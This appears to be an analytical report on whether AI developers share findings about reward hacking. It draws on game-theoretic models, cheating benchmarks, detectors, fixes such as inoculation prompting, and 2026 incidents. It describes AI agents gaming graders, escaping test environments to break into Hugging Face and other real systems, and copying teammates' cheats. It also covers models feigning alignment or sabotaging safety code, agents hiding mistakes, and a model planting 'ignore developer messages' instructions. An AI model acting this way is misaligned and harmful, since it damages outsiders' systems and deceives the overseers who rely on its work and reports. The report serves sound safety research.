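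*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a similar shared danger, although its firms choose how fast to develop AI, not what to tell each other. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, and it becomes more likely as the leading firm's capabilities move further ahead of safety work. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, only restraint is stable. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A developer deciding whether to share is in much the same position when L is in its middle range.

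*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the obstacles to slowing down into discounting, shared hazard and the contest between firms, which correspond to δ, L and the 5 in the example. This suggests that the forces that make developers race also make them secretive. A developer that cares mostly about winning the race will see a rival's improvement as a large loss and give little weight to next year's exchange.

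Even a developer that weighs all this correctly may share too little from everyone else's point of view. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, and found that the supplier may invest too little in safety because it isn't fully paid for the benefit. Sharing has the same problem, since the 8 includes only the receiving developer's gain, not the gains to its customers and the public.

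### Nobody can easily see the withholding

The 0.875 threshold assumes that a developer that withholds is always caught. In practice, a company that receives nothing from a rival can't tell whether the rival withheld a finding or had none to share.

In Naghizadeh and Liu's model, each firm monitors the others and is more likely than not to notice when a partner conceals information, but it occasionally suspects an honest one. If there are more than two firms, they announce their suspicions on a common channel, and they value future payoffs highly enough, they can sustain nearly full sharing. Each firm's payoff doesn't depend on what it reports about others, so no firm gains directly by lying. A central monitor that publishes its own assessments can serve the same purpose.

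In the example, the threshold for δ depends heavily on how often withholding is detected. It rises from 0.875 to about 0.93 if withholding is detected only half the time, and to about 0.99 if it is detected one time in ten. With the lower competitive loss, the threshold at one-in-ten detection is about 0.86, so sharing is much easier to sustain under poor detection when developers lose less by sharing.

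A rule that ends all sharing at the first suspicion can also end it when nobody has withheld anything. If each of the two developers is falsely suspected in one round out of twenty, sharing will stop after about ten rounds on average. Naghizadeh and Liu avoid this with milder penalties. In their two-firm example, a suspected firm can expect less from later rounds and its partner can expect more, and the scheme never punishes both at once.

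Reward hacking is hard to monitor this way because the outside evidence can implicate the wrong company. In computer security, a breach that a firm never reported is evidence of concealment. But a developer that finds a flawed grader, repairs it and says nothing will release a model that cheats less than its rivals' models. An outsider comparing rates of reward hacking, as METR and Gray Swan have done, would be more likely to suspect a company that never found the flaw. Outside evidence is more useful for catching a developer that knows about a hack, hasn't managed to fix it and keeps quiet, because the hack may show up in its released model.

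Two other assumptions in Naghizadeh and Liu's model look weak here. The model treats the firms' suspicions as independent, but five developers who all read the same METR evaluation have one observation between them. Naghizadeh and Liu also acknowledge that it doesn't cover a firm that falsely accuses a partner out of rivalry. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A developer that withholds a finding has the same head start, because training happens months before anyone outside sees the model.

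### Members that know different amounts

The example also assumes that each developer has something equally useful to offer. Suppose the leading developer's finding is worth 8 to its rival, but the rival's is worth only 3 to the leader. Mutual sharing then gives the leader 3 − 2 − 5 = −4 in every round. However much the leader values future rounds, it has no reason to share, because it would do better if nobody did.

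How serious this is depends on how the firms are unequal. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, larger firms have more reason to share, because security spending pays off over more sales and sharing goes along with spending. But their preliminary look at unequal firms suggested that the one better able to use shared information may have less reason to share. In one of the earlier models that Naghizadeh and Liu review, firms share voluntarily when their information is complementary and fall into a prisoner's dilemma when one firm's information can replace the other's. A developer with a good detector and one with many varied environments might therefore make better partners than two developers that have found the same reward hacks.

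A larger group offers more to each member. In the simplest version of Naghizadeh and Liu's model, six firms do better with full sharing than with none as long as each partner's information is worth more than a fifth of the cost of disclosing one's own. But the model keeps that cost the same however many partners there are. The cost of sharing a repaired grader would grow with the number of partners, since five improved competitors take more business than one. Each partner's information would also be worth less as the group grew, because the sixth description of the same hack is worth less than the first.

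### What a rule of use can achieve

In terms of the example, the Forum's rule that members may use shared information only for safety and security is an attempt to cut the competitive loss from 5 to 1. The rule encourages sharing only as far as developers trust their rivals to follow it. If a developer thinks there is an even chance that its rival will use a finding to improve its product anyway, it should count the loss as 3, which raises the threshold from 0.375 to 0.625. Such doubts are reasonable, since a breach of the rule would be hard to prove.

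The rule also makes findings less valuable to the companies that receive them. The threshold of 0.375 assumes that a finding is still worth 8 to the recipient, but a company that obeys the rule gives up any commercial part of that value. If this leaves only 4, mutual sharing is worth 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 to each company, and the threshold rises to 0.75. If it leaves 3, each company gains nothing from sharing. A safety-only rule therefore suits findings whose value lies mostly in preventing harm, such as a detector for agents that try to escape their environment. It may do little to encourage sharing of training fixes, even when everyone complies.

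### Hosts, contribution rules and audits

A neutral host, such as the Forum's staff, could reduce the loss of 2 that a developer takes from review and exposure by checking reports once for everybody and removing names before passing them on. It could also increase sharing if members let it set the level. Gal-Or and Ghose found that a body acting for the firms' joint profit would choose more sharing than the firms would separately, though still less than would be best for society. But a host can also leak reports. Gal-Or and Ghose recount how Next Generation Software Services, a security firm, cut its ties with the reporting centre CERT in 2003 after accusing it of passing vulnerability reports to third parties.

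Removing names also makes it harder for members to see who contributes. A host could keep a private record and tell members only whether each company has met its obligations. Members would then have to trust the host's judgement, and its accuracy would matter as much as that of the central monitor in Naghizadeh and Liu's model.

Contribution rules that require members to submit something to receive anything would stop the most obvious free riding. A host can count reports, but it can't easily tell whether a company has sent its best finding or its least valuable one. In the example, a developer that shares a trivial report and withholds the important one still gets nearly the full 8.

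Gordon and colleagues proposed a stronger remedy, which is to charge each member for the other members' losses and pay it a fixed sum in return. The sum equals the losses expected if everybody shared fully and spent the right amount. Each firm then bears the whole cost of withholding information, and if everybody does share and spend as they should, the charges and payments cancel out on average. However, the host would have to know how each member's risk responds to spending and sharing, and be able to verify actual losses. That is already difficult for security breaches and looks unworkable for reward hacking, because there is no agreed way to price a cheating model and no developer would agree to pay for a competitor's training mistakes.

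Audits address the detection problem more directly. An auditor inside a company could compare the company's internal list of known hacks with what it had submitted, which no outsider can do. If the auditor caught half of all withholding, a fine of more than 14 would cancel the gain of 7 from withholding even in a single round, so sharing would no longer depend on developers being patient. Neither the Forum's published summaries nor the published wording of the White House Accord lists checking what a company has told its rivals as a task for auditors. An auditor would also need a definition of a reportable finding and access to the environments and transcripts that developers most want to protect.

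## Experiments on whether one developer's findings help another

In the worked example, receiving a rival's finding was worth 8 to a developer, on the assumption that what one company learns from its own models also holds for another's. Experimental support for this assumption varies with the kind of material shared. Descriptions of reward hacks carry over well, and companies can already run their test environments on one another's released models. Detectors seem to carry over for obvious cheating. No developer appears to have published a direct test of whether a training fix found at one company works at another.

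### Patterns

Models from different companies cheat in similar ways. In 2025, METR documented reward hacking in models from several developers, and Gui saw different companies' models run similar sequences of commands. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its tests of models' hacking skills, counting any shortcut that was out of scope or against the rules. Every model it examined for cheating tried to take such a shortcut.

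The best evidence that one developer's description of a reward hack helps another comes from auditing benchmarks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the flaws behind past reward-hacking incidents into eight recurring patterns and turns them into a checklist for benchmark designers. It also presents BenchJack, a system that sets coding agents to search a benchmark for possible reward hacks. A developer that received a rival's description would search its own training environments in much the same way. The audit covered benchmarks rather than private training environments, but both consist of tasks with automatic graders, so the same mistakes probably occur in both.

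However, any company can read those eight patterns for free. A confidential channel adds only patterns that aren't public, and outsiders can't know how many there are. The Qwen team's experience suggests that new ones keep appearing, since the team had to keep extending its list of tricks as its model improved.

Stronger models generally cheated more on *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark described below. If the same is true in training, the company with the most capable model meets each new trick first, so it has the most findings to share and the least to learn from other members. In the earlier example of unequal members, such a company had no reason to share. Stronger models may not always cheat more, though. In the Gray Swan results below, one of OpenAI's strongest models cheats least. A released model's low rate could also follow a great deal of cheating in training that the developer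 found and fixed.

Sharing a description of a reward hack also risks encouraging AI agents that read it to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions promised to accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

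Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

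Vaid studied agents reading each other's work rather than companies sharing reports. An engineer who learns of a trick is not going to start faking test results. But a rival's warning might end up in a folder that the recipient's coding agents can also read, and the results suggest that a note condemning the trick would not stop them from copying it. A recipient would therefore need to keep such descriptions away from its agents and out of its training data. The Forum's list of nine permitted uses covers the purposes for which a finding may be used and doesn't deal with this problem.

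### Test environments

Several research groups have each run one set of exploitable tasks on models from many companies. *ImpossibleBench* has the cleanest design. It changes the tests in ordinary coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions fails the tests, so any pass means it cheated. Researchers can therefore compare models from different developers without judging the models' intentions. Frontier models cheated often. Anthropic supplied computing power and credits for the project, which shows that a developer can help fund a test of its competitors' models without exchanging private findings with them.

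Real work is seldom impossible, so *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead tests 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others on multi-step tasks that an honest agent can finish but that also contain tempting shortcuts. An agent could skip a verification step, infer the answer from information left near the task, or tamper with the functions that evaluate its work. Some tasks stand alone and others form chains, with chain length as a proxy for the length of a real assignment. This matters for pooling because a developer running short tests could easily miss a shortcut that appears only late in a long job.

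Companies also run their own scenarios on competitors' models. In a summer 2026 study of harmful behaviour by agents, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on at least 14 models from six developers, including xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The study looked for misalignment in general, not for reward hacking. Still, a company evidently doesn't need a rival's agreement to test how the rival's released models behave in its own environments. It can't see the rival's training this way, though, and cheating may have been much more common there than in the finished product.

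These benchmark results clearly show that a shared environment can reveal a problem. They do not show that a flawed training environment would teach the same bad habit to two companies' models, because the benchmarks only test the models and do not train them.

Sharing can also spoil a test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. A member that gave its best test environment to five competitors would have to trust all five not to train on it, even by accident. If one did, its model might score well because it had seen the tasks, and the test would no longer be informative about that model.

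### The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise of 2025

In a more direct exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety and misalignment tests on the other's publicly released models in the summer of 2025, and both published their results that August. The two companies gave each other temporary special access with relaxed safety filters, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. This let each company see behaviour that the filters might hide from ordinary customers. The access was through an API, an interface for sending a model requests and receiving its answers, so it did not include the other company's training records.

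The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes tests in which OpenAI evaluated Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic evaluated GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic reported that o3 was better aligned than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 offered little resistance to requests for help with planning terrorist attacks, designing biological weapons and making drugs. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed complex instructions well but were more vulnerable to certain jailbreaks than OpenAI's models. In tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time.

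These findings are useful, but they aren't about reward hacking. OpenAI's report has sections on whose instructions a model puts first, jailbreaking, hallucination and scheming (the covert pursuit of a model's own aims), but none on reward hacking. Techzine describes the companies' simulated scenarios as covering misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation. Some of these tests may have come close to the subject, but o3 got the best results in Anthropic's tests even though METR had caught it cheating. This suggests that the tests did not cover reward hacking well, and that a model can do well on one company's alignment tests while having a habit that another organisation's tests expose.

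Anthropic acknowledged that its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks with external tools. Pooled environments would have the same problem, because a company builds its tests around the tools and instructions its own models know, and a rival's model may do worse in an unfamiliar setting. In a test for reward hacking, these failures could raise the measured rate of hacking, because models often look for shortcuts after an honest attempt fails. A recipient would have to adapt the environment before trusting the rate it produced.

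It is also unclear from the exercise whether either company changed its training because of the other's findings. OpenAI noted that GPT-5, which it launched after the tests, had improved in sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse, but developers work on those problems anyway, so the improvement may not have resulted from Anthropic's findings. Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's special access after a dispute over its terms of use. Techzine reports that both companies called the dispute unrelated to the evaluation. Even so, an arrangement between two companies can end over an unrelated dispute, which is an argument for a standing body with its own contract.

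### What Gray Swan's comparison reveals about sharing

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, is the largest recent comparison of cheating rates and covers 20 models. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

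Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes exploiting a grader, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one example from Faisal's account, an agent was asked to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

In the table, the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen come from Gray Swan, and the remaining rates come from Faisal.

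| Model | Developer | Forum member | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Yes | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Yes | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Yes | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Yes | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Yes | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | Yes | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | No | 50.9% |
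| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Yes | 62.8% |

Four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, lists open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among those with the worst results.

Small differences in the table mean little. If each of the 25 scenarios had five runs, a model would have 125 runs, and a single run would be 0.8% of them. The number of runs may be larger, since a scenario can have several variants, but the margins of error are still wide. Claude Opus 5.5's interval, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8%, however, is far too big to be chance.

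The table doesn't show that the Forum isn't working, even though its members produced both the lowest and the highest rate. It also doesn't show that OpenAI and Anthropic are sharing information with each other, even though their models have all seven of the lowest scores.

Rates for Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Engineers at a single company can presumably share findings more freely than any industry body would allow, yet two of Google's models still differ nearly eightfold. Some of that gap must come from differences between the models. Google designs the Flash line to be fast and cheap, and a small model that more often fails to solve tasks honestly has more occasions to look for a shortcut. Models also differ in how much RL they went through, on which tasks, and how recently. Anthropic's figures also vary, from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. Rates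 can also shift with small changes in how the instructions are worded, and a single wording may suit one company's models better than another's.

Such a table also lacks a baseline. Assessing the Forum's effect would require rates from before and after a known exchange of findings, ideally with rates from a similar company that took no part. A high rate at a member company is not evidence against sharing either, because members may never have exchanged findings on reward hacking.

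The table is more useful as a sign of how much pooling might help. OpenAI's knowledge could help Google and xAI a great deal if its low rates come from better graders and monitoring, but it would help them much less if the rates come mostly from the size of its models or its spending on training. The comparison can't show which explanation is right.

Gray Swan has sold services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Faisal reports that the company pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. These commercial ties don't make the results wrong, and the companies with the worst scores are customers too, but few outsiders can repeat the test while its items stay private.

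### Detectors

The easiest way to check whether a detector works on other developers' models is to run it on many companies' models and compare its results with human judgments. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) did roughly this in *EvilGenie*, using programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a public collection. They gave each agent a folder with a starting file, some test cases and a script that runs the tests. The agent could read, change and run everything in the folder, so it could easily fake a result. They also held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

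They then compared three detectors with human review and with one another. The first ran the held-back tests, since a faked solution should pass the visible tests and fail the held-back ones. The second checked whether the agent had edited the test files, and the third used a language model to judge whether the agent had cheated. The language model was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the held-back tests improved on it only slightly. Such a judge is little more than a prompt and a choice of model, so developers could easily share one.

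Ambiguous cases are harder, and they will make up a growing share of the remaining cases as developers remove the crude ones. UK AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. METR's classifier, which OpenAI ran on its own past queries, is the best public example of one organisation's detector working on another's private data. But the classifier relied on written reasoning, and METR had already studied OpenAI's models closely. A detector built on one company's models that mention cheating in their reasoning might miss cheating by another company's models that don't.

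A detector that keeps its accuracy can still be less useful to another developer if that developer's models cheat less often. Suppose a detector catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. In 1,000 runs by a model that cheats 62.8% of the time, it would flag about 565 cheating runs and 19 honest ones. In 1,000 runs by a model that cheats 0.8% of the time, it would flag about 7 cheating runs and 50 honest ones. The first developer could act on nearly every flag, while the second would mostly be investigating honest work. Sharing error rates along with the detector would help each recipient work out what to expect.

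### Fixes

Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in its own production training is the most detailed public account of fixes from a frontier developer. The researchers tested whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks becomes worse in other ways. They first taught a pretrained model about some reward hacks, either by training it on artificial documents that described them or by mentioning them in its instructions. They then trained it by RL in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because the hacks worked there. For comparison, they ran the same training with hacking discouraged.

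The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. The version trained on the documents also got worse on all six tests of misaligned behaviour at about the point where successful cheating passed 2% of attempts. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to be aligned. The comparison model showed no such change. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts then made the misaligned model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

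The researchers found three remedies that worked. They could prevent the model from hacking, make the safety training more varied, or add a line to the training instructions that presented the hack as acceptable. With the third remedy, which they call inoculation prompting, the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. A likely explanation is that permitted hacking doesn't teach the model to see itself as a cheat. Anthropic says it uses the technique to train Claude.

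The study applied these remedies only to Anthropic's models, but an experiment on an OpenAI model supports part of the diagnosis. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training GPT-4.1 on examples of cheating that did little harm raised its rate of successful cheating from 28% to 78% in tasks where cheating did serious harm. Training it only on tasks without any oversight raised the rate of cheating that required the model to evade oversight from 23% to 50%. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

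That result suggests that learned cheating can spread beyond its original setting in more than one company's models, so a warning from Anthropic would have been worth OpenAI's attention. It does not replicate Anthropic's experiment, however. The model learned from written examples, not from RL, and the artificial tasks all had a similar structure. The researchers measured spread from mild to serious cheating, whereas Anthropic measured spread to sabotage and deception. The researchers also didn't test Anthropic's remedies.

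Whether a remedy carries over probably depends on where it acts. Fixes that change the environment, such as locking the test files, don't depend on the model and should work in any environment with the same flaw. Even so, the earlier comparison of two grader patches suggests that a good repair in one place may not be good in another.

Other fixes change what the model learns from a given experience, and inoculation prompting is the clearest case. The effect of its one line of text depends on how a particular model has come to interpret instructions, and each company trains its models differently. At another developer, the line might have a stronger or weaker effect, or side effects that Anthropic never saw.

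A developer that shares inoculation prompting gives up almost no competitive advantage. The prompt is one sentence long and reveals nothing about any environment, and because the model goes on cheating in training, the technique shouldn't make anyone's model a better programmer. This may be part of why Anthropic published it openly, although publishing also brings credit and Anthropic has its own stated reasons for doing safety research. Repairs to graders are more likely to transfer between developers, but a company that shared them would give up a larger competitive advantage.

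### The missing experiment

A direct test would try one developer's fix for reward hacking in another developer's training. The receiving company would start several training runs from the same model, on the same tasks. One run would have no fix, another would have the best fix the company could devise itself, and a third would have its rival's fix. The gain from sharing would be the difference between the second and third runs, both in how much the model cheats and in how many tasks it solves honestly. Comparing only the first and third runs would overstate that gain, because the company would have tried to fix the problem without its rival's help.

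The company would also need a measure of cheating that was not used in training. The Qwen experiment was weak in this respect because it used the same monitor for both. Repeated runs would help too, since two RL runs with identical settings can produce models that behave differently.

Academic groups could run a smaller version on models with openly available weights, by developing a fix on one company's model and applying it unchanged to another's. This would take little enough compute to repeat many times, but it would leave out the production environments and scale of training at frontier developers, where the hardest cases arise. A Forum member could fill that gap by running the comparison on its own tasks and reporting only the differences in the rates of cheating and honest success, while keeping its environments and transcripts private.

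The Forum's entry on safety research seems broad enough to allow the experiment, but it is less clear why members would run it. A company that found a rival's fix better than its own would be admitting a weakness, and one that found it useless would have used computing time to learn something it could have guessed. The developer that supplied the fix would benefit most from the result, because it would learn how useful its finding is to others, but it can't run the test without a partner.

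## How findings travelled between developers in the incidents of 2026

No developer appears to have run that comparison, so the best evidence on how findings move between companies comes from the incidents of 2026. Several developers found that their agents had broken rules to score well, and public accounts show roughly when other developers heard and from whom. The best-documented case is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers.

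### From the first signs to the August reports

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. Agents that got stuck looked for solutions online, guessed that Hugging Face might hold them, and broke into its systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) classifies this as reward hacking and calls it a primary driver of the incident.

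The trouble had started two months earlier, during training, when agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Most of the dates below come from that article and the longer technical report OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
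| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices this and the messages | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to the ExploitGym agents, and they let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5–6 July | After the server crashes, OpenAI takes it offline and reports a software flaw to its maker, JFrog | OpenAI's incident responders, and JFrog (the flaw only) |
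| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which can't identify the intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings, and two outside organisations publish theirs | The public, now including the causes |

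One OpenAI team knew about the unauthorised messages eight weeks before the company told other developers. The leaders who handled the crash on 5 July did not know that agents were using the server as a message board, although that team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had traced activity to the server in June. Agreements between companies cannot fix this kind of failure, because a developer can share only what it has recognised. If OpenAI had understood on 27 June what its staff were looking at, it could have warned others two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

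News of the software flaw travelled much faster. OpenAI told JFrog about it one day after taking the server offline, because software companies have an established practice for reporting flaws and the maker of a product can repair it. No comparable practice exists for reporting an agent's behaviour. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that an agent's misuse of access leaves nothing to patch and no numbered vulnerability to announce.

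Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack from start to finish. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had also informed law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

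The two companies made the connection on 20 July by exchanging private details. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Neither company could probably have confirmed the connection from its own records alone. This is the clearest example from the summer of a confidential exchange that worked, though it was between the developer and its victim, not between rivals.

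In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had left their test environment and taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. This was enough to alert other developers, but to prevent the same behaviour in their own models, they also needed to know the causes, which OpenAI published five weeks later.

According to the August findings, ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already worked out the correct flag from the benchmark's public code. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI's version did not. OpenAI also found that during an earlier training run, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools,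 and that training had reinforced this. Any developer could use these findings to look for impossible tasks in its own environments and check whether its graders reward such probing.

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI models under control, published an independent analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. The analysis is 91 pages long and the report is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

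### What other developers found when they looked

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced three incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed at the time. There was about one incident per 47,000 runs, so nobody was likely to find them by chance.

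These cases are less clearly reward hacking than OpenAI's. The models were doing a hacking exercise, and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the environment connected to the internet. The models may have mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encourages other developers to conduct similar reviews. A few days after it appeared, Meta said that one of its models had carried out a similar attack, according to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*. UK AISI then reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted a malicious update to a real open-source project during the institute's safety tests, which the project's owner spotted and rejected. Google also disclosed incidents later, according to Digital Trends'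 *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents*, as did the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The Indian Express also reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot all disclosed their incidents months after they happened.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes the same sequence, in which developers quickly identified previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its search. For Meta, Google and Moonshot, the public accounts establish the order of events but not the cause, and these companies' own investigations may already have been under way.

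The disclosure gave other developers a reason to search and an idea of where to look, but no detector or training fix. Anthropic's search covered cybersecurity evaluations, where a model might harm outsiders. Searching ordinary training runs for flawed graders would be a different and much larger job. No other developer appears to have said publicly that it changed its training because of OpenAI's August findings.

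### No sign of a notice through the Forum

No public source shows that a notice of any of these incidents passed through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to it, and an attack on another company's servers fits the Forum's published categories much better than an edited test file. A confidential notice would leave no public trace, so one may still have been sent. However, Anthropic says it began its search after OpenAI's public disclosure, which suggests that no earlier private warning had prompted one.

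Even a prompt notice to Forum members would not have reached Hugging Face or Moonshot, neither of which is a member. On 4 August, an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations that Nvidia had brought together proposed a broader channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine reports that the draft provides for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, timely notice to affected organisations, and joint analysis of causes. SAFE might also publish reusable tests and detection rules. The Linux Foundation, which announced the plan, said that "no broadly adopted community framework" existed for sharing AI failures confidentially. The Forum does have a channel, but it covers only six companies and a short list of risks.

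These cases cannot show whether a closed notice works as well as a public one, because no known case involved a closed notice alone. A public announcement puts pressure on other companies, because customers, regulators and journalists will ask whether the same thing has happened there. Anthropic might have searched less thoroughly, or not at all, after a closed notice from a competitor. But a developer might send a closed notice weeks before it was ready to go public. And if a closed notice had prevented an incident, outsiders would probably never have heard of it.

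The Hugging Face disclosure is also poor evidence that developers volunteer bad news. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace*, a LessWrong commentary, gives OpenAI some credit for disclosing quickly once it knew, but points out that Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the authorities and that OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet.

OpenAI had more choice in the case of the dormant German wiki, where its agents wrote thousands of posts. SiliconANGLE reports that outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept the episode hidden while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as misalignment similar to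 cases it had already shared, whereas the Hugging Face attack had followed its usual process for security incidents. How staff classified an event therefore seems to have affected whether anyone outside heard about it.

Affected organisations could also wait a long time to be told. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government agency Services Australia that OpenAI's agents had breached a website for Medicare statistics, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.

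### OpenAI's framework for publishing incidents

On 16 September, OpenAI published the framework for misalignment reports that it had promised after the wiki episode. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe how it works in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which will generally involve other organisations, take longer. Security or legal obligations can delay the details, although OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating. An employee who disagrees with a decision to keep a case private can take it to senior leadership.

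The attack on Hugging Face would presumably have gone on the slow track, so the fixed deadlines apply to the less serious cases. The deadlines also depend on someone noticing a problem. The agent that uploaded its own answer and cited it did so in October 2025, according to The Indian Express, and OpenAI discovered this on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. OpenAI therefore took about seven months to notice the problem and nearly four more to publish it. Two more recent cases, which OpenAI discovered on 9 July and 9 August, became public after 69 and 38 days. The framework should shorten delays of that kind considerably.

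At least three of the six published incidents involve reward hacking or something close to it. One is the uploaded citation. In another, agents in separate training attempts exchanged requests and answers through the internal package server. In a third, models in training wrote themselves instructions to hide their mistakes after cheating. In the other cases, a model searched for exposed access keys and then invented the earnings figures it had failed to find; agents shared a workbook through public websites despite being told to use only local files; and an unreleased model inserted instructions to ignore developer messages into its own summaries.

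According to Financial Express, OpenAI said it publishes examples of misalignment partly because they may help identify problems that other developers will meet as their systems reach similar capabilities. It dropped a plan to collect several incidents before each release and now intends to publish even before it has fully fixed a problem.

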